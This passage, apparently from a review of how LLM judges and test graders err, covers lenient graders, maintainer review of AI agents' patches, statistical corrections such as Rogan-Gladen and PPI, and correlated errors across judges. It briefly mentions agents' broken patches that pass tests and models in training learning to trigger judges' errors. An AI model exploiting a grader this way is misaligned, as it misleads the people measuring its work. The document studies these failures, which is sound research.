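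Some graders are stricter. Rajan also took correct outputs from 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways and ran the official graders on them. Of the 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. Direct searches for wrong answers that pass had missed all the problems in the other five, so planting faults is a useful way to test graders.

### A judge of repaired tests

Developers who find a loose test can ask an LLM to write a better one and another LLM to check that it works. Rajan tried this on tasks where Sonnet 4 had found wrong patches that passed the original tests. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on it, so those 65 would have rejected correct work.

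An LLM judge read the new tests and predicted whether each would block its wrong patch. It used a form of Ugare and Chandra's semi-formal reasoning and, in most versions of the experiment, took a vote of three verdicts. Across four versions, the judge predicted 92 times that a test would work. Running the tests could check 61 of these predictions, and 30 of the 61 were wrong.

| Result of running the test | Verdicts |
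|---|---|
| Passes the reference solution and fails the wrong patch, as the judge said | 31 |
| Fails the reference solution | 14 |
| Passes both, so it blocks nothing | 16 |

Some versions first discarded any test that failed on the reference solution. This removed the easiest errors to catch, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts. In the version without this step, the judge marked seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

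The experiment covers only eight tasks with real faults, and the judge came from the same model family as the test writer. The figures also cover only the judge's approvals, so they measure only its precision. Even so, they are a clear reason not to use an unchecked judge to repair labels that researchers will later use to check judges. Running each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch is a much more reliable check.

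### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Even a patch that meets every requirement of the task may not be good enough for the project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing who had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each agent's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would accept an agent's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

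After this adjustment, maintainers still wouldn't have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by the tests. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests should ideally have caught those failures.

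The study doesn't show that half of the "correct" labels are wrong, because a maintainer can reject a patch that works. The agents also couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, a judge that rejected the same patches as the maintainers would seem far too harsh when checked against the tests. Before calling those rejections mistakes, researchers have to decide whether the judge should predict if code works or if maintainers would accept it.

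METR found little sign of tests that reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of issues like this could still be as high as 19%. If a maintainer rejected a working patch for its style, the review would also miss that the tests were wrong to fail it. OpenAI had concentrated on tasks where overly strict tests were most likely.

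## Correcting for a lenient judge

A judge's pass rate combines the correct outputs it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts. If a developer has measured both error rates on labelled outputs, some algebra can recover the true pass rate. With s as the true share of correct outputs,

reported rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for s gives

true rate = (reported rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

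Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J.

The example judge accepts 96% of correct patches and rejects 25% of wrong ones. If it reports a pass rate of 85.5%, the corrected rate is (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%. But if the judge actually rejects 30% of wrong patches, the corrected rate is 0.155 / 0.26, or about 60%, and if it rejects 20%, the corrected rate is 34%. When a judge rejects few wrong patches, a small error in measuring that share therefore causes a large error in the corrected rate. For a judge that rejects 90% of wrong patches, the same five-point errors would move a corrected rate of 50% only to 47% or 53%.

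The formula can also give impossible answers. If the example judge accepted 70% of patches, the corrected pass rate would be −24%. A judge that accepts 75% of wrong patches should accept at least 75% of any large batch, so a negative result suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to that batch.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates come from a limited number of labelled outputs, known as the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

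variance = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − s)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

R is the reported rate on n unlabelled outputs, and the calibration set has m₀ wrong outputs and m₁ correct ones. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. The paper adds small adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the example judge grades 4,000 patches, and the calibration set has 100 correct patches and 100 wrong ones. The corrected rate is then 50%, plus or minus about 23 points. Grading millions more patches would reduce the margin only to 22 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Using two wrong patches for each correct one in the calibration set would reduce the margin to about 21 points.

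If the developer instead ignored the judge and ran the tests on 200 random patches, the margin would be only seven points. The paper calculates that, given unlimited free verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth using. At 90% accuracy, it helps if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

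Other methods make better use of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how much the judge overstates the pass rate on a labelled random sample, then subtracts that amount from the reported rate. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the true pass rate in the labelled sample and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Its formulas give these margins for 200 labelled patches and 4,000 unlabelled ones, if half the patches work.

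| Method | Judge with rates of 96% and 25% | Judge with rates of 96% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no judge | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±23 points | ±4.5 points |
| PPI | ±7.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.6 points | ±3.8 points |

With the weaker judge, 4,000 verdicts are worth about as much as 18 extra labels. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) attributes this theoretical limit to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt.

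PPI can give a wrong estimate when the labels come from a system other than the one being evaluated. Suppose they come from an older agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The example judge would report 89.7% for that agent, an overstatement of 19.7 points. Subtracting this from the new agent's reported 85.5% would give 65.8% instead of the true 50%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 50%, provided the judge's error rates were the same for both agents.

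Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This introduces some bias but reduces variance, which helps most when labels are scarce. A version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method.

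### Fourteen judges of feedback to students

Jain and colleagues compared voting with a statistical correction. They gave 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students to 14 models. Each model wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and all 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Experts labelled the comments by six of the models, counting a comment as invalid if it was incorrect or described code that wasn't in the program. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across these six models.

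Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. With a J of 0.37, it still distinguishes valid comments from invalid ones much better than the example judge, whose J is 0.21.

The team then used several methods to estimate each model's share of valid comments.

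| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Four objections reject a comment, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with no labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

The worst single error was an underestimate by one judge, which accepted 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments although 92.8% were valid. Missing verdicts also made the majority vote too strict, because a comment needed eight "valid" votes out of 14 to pass and the judges gave no usable verdict 9.7% of the time. The four-objection rule was much less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counts only "invalid" votes.

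That rule accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones, while the majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid ones. The rule still accepted most invalid comments, but its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. If 93% of comments are valid, it wrongly rejects about 4% of all comments and wrongly accepts about 5%. If only half were valid, it would still accept 82%. The 2.8-point result therefore depends on nearly all the tested models being about equally good. The team also needed labels to choose four as the threshold.

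The regression applies the formula for the reported rate to every pairing of judge and model. There are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each of the 14 models, and two rates for each of the 14 judges. The regression estimates the unknowns by fitting the observed rates and penalising differences from the known labels. Without labels, it can't distinguish good feedback from lenient judging. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly argues that when a model estimates judges' biases, the size of the correction comes from the analyst's assumptions rather than the data, except for position bias.

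With one labelled model, the regression matched the four-objection rule, and with five, its error fell to 1.2 points. But this comparison favors the regression. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six separate errors, not the largest. Predicting, without a judge, that each model would match the average of the other five would be off by only 2.3 points on average, about twice the regression's error.

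### Why more judges add little

More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently missed 75% of them, only 1.8% would have got past every judge. No voting rule can catch these comments, because no judge flagged them.

Kohli measures this overlap by converting a jury into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

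where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. He tested nine judges from seven model families on RewardBench and on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to one another. On the first of those sets, MNLI, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/r, or 2.6.

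| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The best stable method among the more sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

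The labels for the sentence questions are majority opinions among 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. But even on MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the jury was worth only 2.7 votes. Finding the best single judge also requires labels, and a jury can beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family than between families (0.53 compared with 0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

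Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts by Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Newer models share errors too, even when they work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best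 single judge. The labels are human ratings, and some of the shared errors could come from raters following unstated conventions that none of the models knew.

### Error rates that change with the system

Both the Rogan-Gladen correction and the regression assume that a judge's error rates stay the same for new systems. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and other evidence suggests it is often false.

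Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong maths solutions but 17% of a much stronger model's. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, and the stronger model is right half the time. It will then accept 89% of the stronger model's solutions. A developer who corrects this figure using the judge's error rates on the weaker model will estimate the stronger model's accuracy at 90%, which is slightly further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

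The other error rate, the share of correct responses that a judge rejects, changes with task difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, gives figures from the same experiments. A judge with no reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Using error rates measured on easy tasks to correct scores on hard ones would therefore make a new model look worse than it is.

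*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can distort a comparison between two models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Estimate | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
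| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

Using the same error rates for both models divides the uncorrected difference between them by J. This can't change which model leads, and if the wrong one leads, it enlarges that lead. In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction gave a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points, which excludes zero but has the wrong sign. Measuring the error rates separately for each model widened the interval to −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead.

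Checking whether the judge's J differs between models isn't always enough. On maths, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, even though the models were practically equal.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model's own outputs and reporting J, the difference in J between the models, and confidence intervals for both. If J is low or differs between models, the developer should make a weaker claim rather than look for the correction that gives the best result. This advice is sensible, but it requires new labels for every new model, so using a judge saves much less labeling work.

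### Filters and training rewards

Even a perfect correction changes only the average. If 2,000 of 4,000 patches work, the example judge accepts 3,420, including 1,500 broken ones. The correction can show that about half the patches work, but not which ones. That is enough for a leaderboard, which reports the pass rate, but a developer who uses the judge as a filter still keeps all 1,500 broken patches.

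Asking the judge about the same output several times improves a filter only if the judge's mistakes vary from one time to the next. An average false positive rate of 75% could mean that the judge has a 75% chance of accepting any broken patch each time it is asked, or that it always accepts three-quarters of broken patches and always rejects the rest. Requiring three acceptances would lower the rate to 42% in the first case but leave it at 75% in the second. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore allows the chance of a wrong acceptance to differ between outputs. It recommends measuring that chance on the generator's own mistakes, not on artificial mistakes or another model's.

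The correction doesn't fix a training reward either. A developer could apply the formula to each verdict, replacing "accept" with (1 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 1.19 and "reject" with (0 − 0.75) / 0.21 = −3.57. These rewards average 1 for correct patches and 0 for wrong ones, but an accepted wrong patch still gets the same reward as an accepted correct one. The correction has no effect in GSPO, the algorithm that Shum and colleagues used, because standardising the scores within each group cancels it.

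In training, the type of error matters more than the average error rate. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. Two judges with the same average error rates would get the same correction, even if a model could exploit only one of them.

Some methods adjust individual verdicts using more information about each output. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes one that raised accuracy by about 4.6 points on average, but it can correct only errors that follow a pattern in that information. *Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar limit when calibrating a cheap judge against a stronger one. Adjusting the scores removed the cheap judge's leniency, but its verbosity scores contained almost no useful information, so the stronger judge still had to grade verbosity. When a judge lacks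 the information to reach the right verdict, a developer needs new evidence to correct it, such as another test or human review of the cases that a verifier like VeriCUA leaves undecided.
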